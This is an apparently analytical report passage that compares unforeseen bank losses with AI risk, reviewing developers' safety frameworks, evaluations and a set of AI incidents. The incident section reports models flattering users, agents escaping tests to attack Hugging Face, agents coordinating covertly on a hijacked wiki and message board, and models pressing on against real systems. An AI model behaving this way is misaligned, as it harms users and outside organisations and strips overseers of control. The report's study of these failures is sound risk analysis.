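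Groups with more AI staff lost more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share went with 24% higher losses relative to assets, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group, and with 22% to 30% more very large losses. The higher losses were in external fraud, client and business practices, and, less certainly, system failures. McLemore and Mihov found no clear link for the other four event types.

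The link could run the other way if banking groups with heavy losses hire AI specialists to reduce them. To test this, McLemore and Mihov looked at where each group's science and engineering staff in 2010 had studied. Groups that already recruited from universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire AI specialists later, for reasons that probably had little to do with their losses. The result held when they used only the variation in AI hiring explained by these university ties. Groups with high past losses also did not later hire more AI staff than other groups.

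The timing is less clear. Losses rose about a year after a group increased its AI staff, with no significant effect before or after that. McLemore and Mihov infer that the losses come from adjusting to AI and fade as banks learn. That is plausible, but a smaller lasting effect would be hard to detect in a sample of 36 groups. Strong risk management seemed to reduce the losses, although the data on its quality covered only 17 groups and stopped in 2013.

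The study has two larger limits. Its data end before generative AI, so most of the systems were probably prediction tools for tasks such as lending and fraud detection. It also counts specialists rather than systems and does not trace any individual loss to an AI failure, so the 24% is not the share of bank losses that AI causes.

Client and business practices made up 70.2% of the money lost in these confidential reports, close to the regulatory share of the largest public losses. Public loss records might exaggerate penalties because regulators announce them, but the similar shares suggest that publicity explains little of the pattern.

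### Differences between banks and AI developers

Most banks survive their operational losses and can then change what they do. Lloyds set aside almost £22 billion for payment protection insurance and stayed in business. The Shuttle also became safer mainly after disasters, with its estimated risk falling by about 40% after Challenger and 35% after Columbia. Some AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic, might leave no comparable chance to correct the mistake. This makes unforeseen AI failures more harmful, which justifies more searching for them beforehand than the bank record alone would. It does not make AI failures any more likely to be unforeseen.

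AI developers may find the size of some physical harms easier to estimate than banks found their penalties. Banks' largest losses depended on what regulators decided years after the conduct, so a bank had to predict both its own failures and the politics of how they would be punished. The number of people a pathogen kills does not depend on a later settlement. AI developers' own legal costs, however, may be no easier to estimate than banks' penalties were.

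Banks record thousands of small losses a year and can use them to estimate frequencies, while no AI developer has a comparable record of real harm. But a developer can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which a bank cannot do with a trading desk. Developers may therefore have better evidence than banks ever had on the frequency of behaviour that shows up in tests, but they have much worse evidence on rare and severe harm.

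That evidence also goes out of date faster. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for several launch vehicles, the chance of failure took about 40 flights to halve as engineers fixed each fault that appeared. A new AI model can have abilities its predecessor lacked, which brings back some of that early risk, though less if developers carry fixes forward, as Delta's engineers did from Thor. Even a small change can raise risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. On balance, frequent releases should make the unforeseen share larger for AI than for banks.

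Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the companies share a model. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in ten million. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw triggers every failure, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 fail at once. Banks had a milder version of this problem when they sold the same products. Michael Hsu, a former head of the US national bank regulator, warns in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks' reliance on outside AI models goes beyond their usual reliance on suppliers. However, a developer can correct every copy of a shared model at once if somebody notices the flaw in time.

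### Which bank findings carry over

The specific percentages estimated for unforeseen bank losses do not apply to AI. The 42% estimate is based on three products sold by one industry, and the wider range of 63% to 85% depends on penalties that regulators chose.

The figures that also apply to AI come from statistics rather than from banking. If an AI developer had 250 recorded incidents and a tail as heavy as the invented bank's, its estimate of the one-in-a-thousand-year loss would have the same ninefold range, even if its products and harms never changed.

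Several findings carry over to AI as patterns. A few events are likely to account for most of the harm, and one cause may hit many organisations at once, probably more severely than it did among banks. People are also likely to have known about many of the worst failures in some form beforehand, as they did with payment protection insurance, the Shuttle's seals and flooding in Thailand, three cases with little else in common. These examples make this last pattern look more secure than it is, because researchers rarely revisit the risk estimates of systems that never failed, and disasters without prior warning leave them less to find.

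The finding that past losses help to rank banks applies only weakly to AI. Developers probably also differ in lasting ways, such as the quality of their controls, but there are few of them to compare and their products change quickly.

Other findings from the bank record should not be applied to AI. The 827 days that a business-practice loss took to reach the accounts reflect complaints, courts and accounting rules. The mix of event types reflects what banks sell, and the filing rules explain why no losses fall outside the listed categories. Hsu gives examples from other parts of banking in which the categories themselves failed. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors sorted deposits in several standard ways, but whether a deposit was insured suddenly mattered most. AI developers' threat lists are newer than the banks' categories and mostly narrower, so harms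 that fit no category could be a larger part of the problem for AI than for banking.

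## Published documents: what AI developers commit to test for

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. These documents record promises but are poor evidence of how the companies divide their effort, because no framework sets aside a share of staff time or computing power for unlisted dangers.

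### Three threat lists

The frameworks in use in late 2026 differ in age. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but the company was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

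| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | How a danger gets onto the list | Commitment to look beyond the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | The company chooses, and must publish its criteria | None specific |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Continues to assess whether other areas pose severe risks |
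| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | The danger must meet five criteria | Studies five further areas, which it has already named |

The lists overlap only partly. Google and OpenAI have thresholds for cyberattack, while Anthropic's policy has none. Only Google has one for manipulation. Anthropic may still test for risks that have no threshold in its policy, since it covers any further legal requirements in separate documents.

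Google sets its thresholds by identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. If a model reaches none of them, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because it should lack the capabilities needed for the severe scenarios. That reasoning depends on how complete the list of scenarios is. Google commits to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks, but it gives no method or timetable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new edition an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

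The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists OpenAI's five criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The requirement that a danger be measurable excludes unforeseen dangers until someone notices them and works out how to test for them.

Anthropic must explain its choice of threat models in a Risk Report every three to six months, so critics can at least dispute its reasoning. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) spends about two pages defending the claim that its threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient, and about twelve on the claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. "Unknown" here refers only to harmful tendencies that Anthropic's tests failed to detect, since misalignment itself is already a listed threat model.

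Anthropic's policy doesn't direct outside reviewers to challenge the list of risks, though they could. Anthropic asks them whether a report contains enough information to assess the "identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, and where they disagree with its main claims. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if its oversight trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

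The policy's change log has a rare published account of the trade-offs in testing. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough work and better methods. In the same revision it dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, one of the few resource figures in any framework. But in the argument that replaced the fixed tests, Anthropic still had to show how far a model was from its listed thresholds, so the 2024 changes gave it more freedom to choose its testing methods than to choose which risks to test for.

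Other developers have similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares 12 of them. All 12 include a policy for updating the document, which lets a company add a danger once somebody has recognised it. Only seven cover capability elicitation, which is a serious effort to find out what a model can do.

### OpenAI's search for unknown risks

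The first edition of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, went further than any of the current three. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Under the heading "unknown unknowns", the company promised to maintain a process for identifying and analysing new categories of catastrophic risk. It would follow outside research, watch for new kinds of misuse and regularly consider whether to add a category. It gave its Preparedness team the practical work on the framework, including research, evaluations and monitoring.

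This was still a modest promise. OpenAI did not specify how many people would search or for how long, and most of the process was watching for evidence that would arrive anyway. Outsiders had little chance of checking whether anyone was searching.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for the first time in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new edition has no equivalent to the earlier edition's standing search. The closest is a set of Research Categories, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI thinks these could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and it is developing threat models and tests for them.

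In one respect, OpenAI's Research Categories are more useful than its earlier promise to search for new dangers, because they name specific ones, such as sandbagging, that researchers can start building tests for now. They also solve part of the problem with requiring dangers to be "measurable", because OpenAI can list a danger while people learn to measure it. But OpenAI has replaced the search for new dangers with a list of familiar ones.

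OpenAI has since concluded that the 2025 edition is too narrow. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face intrusion, calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". It also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

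The main remedy so far is more monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The monitoring covers unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A detector for data theft could catch a theft by a route no tester had imagined, but only once the model was attempting it, and other kinds of harm could still go undetected.

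It's also unclear who would run a renewed search. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

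The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within the first group, finding unknown risks is worth 20% of the score. Of that 20%, open-ended red teaming by the company's own staff accounts for 70% and by outsiders for 30%. Most companies scored close to zero on both.

Those zeros have little effect on the companies' overall scores. The best scores in the four groups are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, which average to the overall 54%, so the groups evidently count equally. Finding unknown risks is therefore worth 20% of 25%, or 5% of the total. A company at the median that went from zero to full marks on it would rise from 18% to 23% overall, and a company that made no attempt to find unknown risks could in principle score 95%.

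The 20% is not based on any measurement of how much harm comes from unlisted dangers. The principle that a company should look for unknown risks comes from aviation and nuclear power, but the number does not. Its closeness to 21%, the low end of the range for the share of bank losses caused by unforeseen mechanisms, is a coincidence. Even an exact figure for AI would not determine how much searching to do, because that also depends on how much an hour of searching finds. If share of risk were the only consideration, NASA's margin for a new system developed under time pressure would suggest a weight much larger than 20%.

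There is still a reasonable case for keeping the weight small. The researchers grade written commitments, and a company can easily add a sentence about open-ended red teaming, so a heavy weight would reward companies just for writing it. The 70/30 split is harder to defend, since Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders, not its internal evaluations, caught its models' recent breaches of test environments. However, a few incidents at one company are weak evidence for any particular split.

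The scores may also be out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Google revised its framework in April. More importantly, the researchers graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that commitments on paper may not match what companies do. Anthropic has promised little open searching in writing, for example, but its behavioural audit includes some sessions meant to draw out surprising behaviour. A company could also promise a search and not carry it out, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to involve internal auditors, who could check that the search takes place.

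### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list with a duty to look further. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider information about the model and similar ones, along with general sources such as research literature, past incidents and expert opinion. They then decide which of these risks are systemic and write scenarios for them. This duty is broader than any the three companies had set themselves, because it starts from possible harms to people and society instead of a list of model abilities. However,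 much of the work is desk research, and each company decides which of its own model's risks are systemic.

The code separately requires "open-ended testing", which should look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. This is part of the rules for evaluating a systemic risk that the company has already identified. Someone testing for cyber offence must therefore allow for routes that nobody predicted, but the wording does not clearly oblige anyone to test a model with no particular risk in mind. Of the four degrees of surprise, the testing rule covers unforeseen mechanisms within a listed category, and only the desk research covers missing categories. The code sets no minimum share of effort for either.

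### Evaluations in recent safety reports

The reports that companies issue with new models are closer to actual practice than the frameworks. Here, an evaluation in these reports counts as listed if the developer chose both the danger and the way to test for it. It is partly open-ended if testers could choose their own approach but the developer had fixed the danger or the scoring. It is open-ended only if testers could look for and report any kind of harm.

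The examples come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Report | Evaluation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two long virology tasks | Listed |
| Anthropic | Virology questions with images | Listed |
| Anthropic | Automated behavioural audit | Partly open-ended |
| Google | Assessment against thresholds for weapons of mass destruction | Listed |
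| Google | Additional fixed tests on the same weapons | Listed |
| Google | Outside testing on the same weapons | Partly open-ended at most |
| Google | Checks for test awareness and deliberate underperformance | Listed |

None of the seven examples is fully open-ended. They are not a complete inventory of either report, so the proportions mean little. The result also depends on how "open-ended" is defined. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, to include testing in which outside laboratories bring their own methods, and Google's outside testing might qualify under that definition.

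Page counts are a poor measure of how much effort went into each kind of testing. Google's assessment against its critical threshold for these weapons takes up about five pages and the outside testing about one, but a trial with human volunteers can take months and fill a single page, while a set of automated tests can take an afternoon and fill ten. Page counts probably understate open-ended work in particular, because a search that finds nothing leaves testers with little to write about.

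Even ambitious red teaming often concerns a listed danger. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounties. It met the goal in October 2026, ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The attackers choose their own methods, but they all target classifiers that guard against biological weapons. A system that excels at this may be no better than its predecessor at noticing harms unrelated to biology.

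Public benchmarks have gaps even for risks that regulators have listed. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort about 195,000 benchmark questions by the risks in the EU code. More than half concerned a model's tendency to make things up. Almost none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to losing control of AI. Companies test for some of these privately, so the gap in their own work is smaller. But the finding complicates the contrast between listed and unlisted dangers, because a danger can be listed for years before anyone builds a decent public test for it.

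### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some outside evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

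OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An agreed scope is a kind of threat list. Apollo's staff have time to follow an unexpected lead within their four questions about subversion, but they are not assigned to look into fraud, manipulation or failures in hospitals that use the model. METR's arrangement at Anthropic leaves more room for discovery, because people with an employee's access can come across problems that nobody asked them to investigate. Whether they pursue them will depend on how much of their time is already committed. METR's staff seem willing to criticise their host, since METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Anthropic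 Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this subject.

The comparison with bank examiners is not very reassuring. Examiners were already working inside the largest American banks before 2008, and those banks still sold the mortgage securities that later caused them heavy losses. Nobody knows how much worse the losses would have been without the examiners. An examiner who checks a bank against the rules will tend to find breaches of the rules, and an embedded evaluator with a fixed set of questions may likewise tend to find the problems those questions cover.

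In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside leading laboratories and require risk assessments and outside testing.

### What the lists achieve

A threshold can help lead a company to halt major training work. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Partly because of that evidence and partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also imposed its strictest security rules on all work involving Astra. A report of alarming hacking ability from an open-ended red team might have had the same effect, but managers would first have had to agree on what counted as alarming, with a release approaching.

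Regulators' lists can also lead a company to cover a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and handled it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the EU code and Californian law. This framework covers harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Without the regulators' list, OpenAI would have had less reason to address the subject again in a formal risk document.

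GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes AI developers' frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives the listed commitments some force but may discourage open-ended ones. A company's lawyers have a reason to leave out a promise to look for dangers nobody has named, because proving that the company had searched thoroughly enough would be harder than proving that it had run a virology test before release.

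Banks had the right category for their costliest losses but made mistakes within it, and AI companies could be doing the same with "cyberattack" or "loss of control". If so, they would gain more from harder and more unusual tests within the existing categories than from adding a fifth or sixth.

The lists of risks that developers commit to test for are becoming more alike. Google's four areas correspond closely to the four named in the EU code, and OpenAI's governance document has the same four. Companies read one another's frameworks, and regulators draw on them. A developer that checks its list against its competitors' will find a good deal of agreement, but agreement between lists with common origins is weak evidence that they are complete.

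## Incident records: which AI failures were on the lists beforehand

Real failures test a developer's threat list better than a competitor's list does. As with the banks, it is fair to compare each failure only with the list in force when it began. The cases below are among the best documented, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each degree of surprise is.

### A model that flattered its users

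On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them.

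OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results on tests of coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

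Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were good. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The trial also relied partly on users' ratings, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users. The only warning came from the experts' unscripted conversations, which were the closest thing to open-ended testing in the process.

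OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release and began withdrawing the update the next day. It then added sycophancy tests and decided that bad behaviour could block a release even without a precise measurement.

People had foreseen the danger of flattery but had not tested for it. Someone who read only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would call it a missing category. The edition published ten days before the release defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and flattery was never likely to meet that definition.

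### Long conversations with vulnerable users

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died that April sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him over several months and encouraged him, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. On the day the parents sued, it acknowledged that safeguards that work in short exchanges can become less reliable in long ones.

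OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide. It was also researching emotional reliance, but said in May 2025 that this work was not yet part of its release process. The company added that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. There was already a public precedent from October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months.

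The danger was therefore foreseen but missing from the release tests. If the mechanism is defined narrowly, as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation, OpenAI arguably foresaw the category of harm but not the mechanism. OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This estimate measures distress among users, not harm caused by the model.

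The thresholds in formal lists can exclude harm of this kind even when the total is large. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million users came to serious harm, that would be 500 people in 500 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

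### Sexualised images of real people

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. People used it to undress women and children in pictures. The company restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further limits on 14 January, according to Newswav.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The group's estimate of 23,338 images of children is scaled up from about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized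 Images* notes that the group did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented.

In a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Musk said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal and suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users needed only a photograph and a few plain words.

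 xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and apps that undress people in photographs had been notorious for years. This was a danger that the company had foreseen but did not act on, though xAI may also have underestimated how many images people would make.

Outsiders noticed within days, but the remedies were slow. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on 15 January users in the UK, France and Belgium could still produce images of real people in swimwear. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its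 existing ones.

### Agents that left their tests

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much larger than it first appeared. OpenAI had meant the AI agents involved to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

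OpenAI had named part of this danger 15 months earlier, when it warned in the cybersecurity section of its Preparedness Framework that models able to get around isolation or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. In late May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion only on 20 July.

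OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The agents took limited private data and several credentials. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

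The incident is best classified as a danger foreseen but not acted on, although the cooperation among hundreds of supposedly separate agents is a good reason to prefer "mechanism unforeseen". The evidence for the early warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July.

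OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review in late July and found all three incidents within two days. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

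Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left them connected. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer model in another case stopped.

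Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in sessions that the first review had overlooked, according to Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated its targets as part of the approved exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%.

Anthropic had considered deliberate escape. In April 2026 its testers told an earlier model to try to break out of an isolated environment, and it succeeded, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Deliberate escape differs from attacking a real company in the belief that it is fictional, and Anthropic accepts that it must change how it models threats from such tests. But checking whether a supposedly isolated computer is connected to the internet is a routine precaution,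 so a strict reader could call this another failure to act on a known danger.

Irregular also tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that a similar mistake had let one of the models break into a real website. So two developers had the same kind of failure through one supplier, much as several banks had losses from the same product.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a separate incident in three days, while Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for at least six months. AISI began a test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July through general monitoring of network traffic, and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond their permitted targets, two of them involving an OpenAI model. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found no evidence that anyone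 was harmed.

### The German wiki

OpenAI agents also took over a German programming wiki earlier in 2026 and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

The wiki incident comes closest to having no category. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of AI agents fits neither cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. However, the incident falls under loss of control in the code's list of risks, and only the mechanism was new. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, and promised to publish a disclosure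 framework.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Most developers, by contrast, had listed cyberattack for years. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for espionage. The group automated 80% to 90% of the campaign, according to AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*. Anthropic said the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The company detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts, notified the victims and improved its detection.

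Anthropic's policy at the time named cyber operations as needing further investigation but set no threshold for them. The company wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Anthropic therefore foresaw the mechanism but underestimated its size or frequency. Listing the danger did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic was already watching for this kind of misuse and could intervene during the campaign.

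### Classifying the cases

| Failure | Classification | Reason | Another defensible classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Foreseen, not tested | Staff had discussed it, but no release test measured it | No category, judged by the Preparedness Framework alone |
| Long chatbot conversations | Foreseen, not tested | OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not added it to release tests | Mechanism unforeseen, if the mechanism is weakening safeguards |
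| Grok's sexualised images | Foreseen, not acted on | xAI's own rules banned them | Size underestimated |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Foreseen, not acted on | OpenAI had named the danger, and a team saw early signs | Mechanism unforeseen, because separate agents cooperated |
| Anthropic models in real systems | Mechanism unforeseen | Models took real companies for fictional ones | Foreseen, not acted on, because checking isolation is routine |
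| German wiki | Mechanism unforeseen | Loss of control was a listed risk, but not in this form | No category, judged by the EU's reporting rules |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Size or frequency underestimated | Anthropic expected such attacks, but not so soon at this scale | Foreseen, not acted on, if earlier blocking was feasible |

On the preferred reading, four of the seven failures were foreseen but not tested for or acted on, and none lacked a category. On the alternative reading, two were foreseen but not tested for or acted on, and two lacked a category. The number with an unforeseen mechanism or a missing category therefore rises from two to four.

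Hindsight probably leads to too many failures being labelled "foreseen". In a large company, somebody has usually mentioned almost any danger, and investigators look for such warnings only after a failure. A stricter standard would count a failure as foreseen only if the warning was specific enough to suggest a test. The sycophancy case meets this standard easily, because OpenAI could add the test soon afterwards. OpenAI's general warning about models getting around isolation is less convincing on its own, but its staff saw specific signs in May.

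### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, which editors group into incidents. The espionage campaign, for example, is one incident with 34 reports. MIT's incident tracker has the same gaps because it takes its incidents from that database, then uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity of harm. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify it.

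Automatic collection covers more stories but introduces errors. The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the takeover of the German wiki, so a count of entries would include the same event at least three times. Two of the entries give the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the takeover from May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

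The monitor also separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) classifies a chief executive's warning about a new product as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) covers the disputed disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team. These entries may help readers follow the news, but they are not comparable with a bank's loss records.

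The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. TIME magazine found that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October, and that reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. The growth in malicious use is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in late 2023 to about 300 million in late 2024. If AI use as a whole had grown as fast, the number of incidents per user would have fallen by about half from 2023 to 2024.

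### Why the databases cannot give a share of harm

Unlike banks' losses, AI incidents have no common unit. The Grok case involves about 3 million images, the Anthropic cases three organisations, and the chatbot lawsuit one death. If we count deaths, all the harm in the seven cases falls under "foreseen, not tested", but if we count organisations that Anthropic's own models entered during tests, it all falls under "mechanism unforeseen". Converting everything into money would give a result that depends mostly on the price put on a death or a humiliating image.

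Even descriptions of the same harm differ. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual, although the study that produced the figure did not assess consent.

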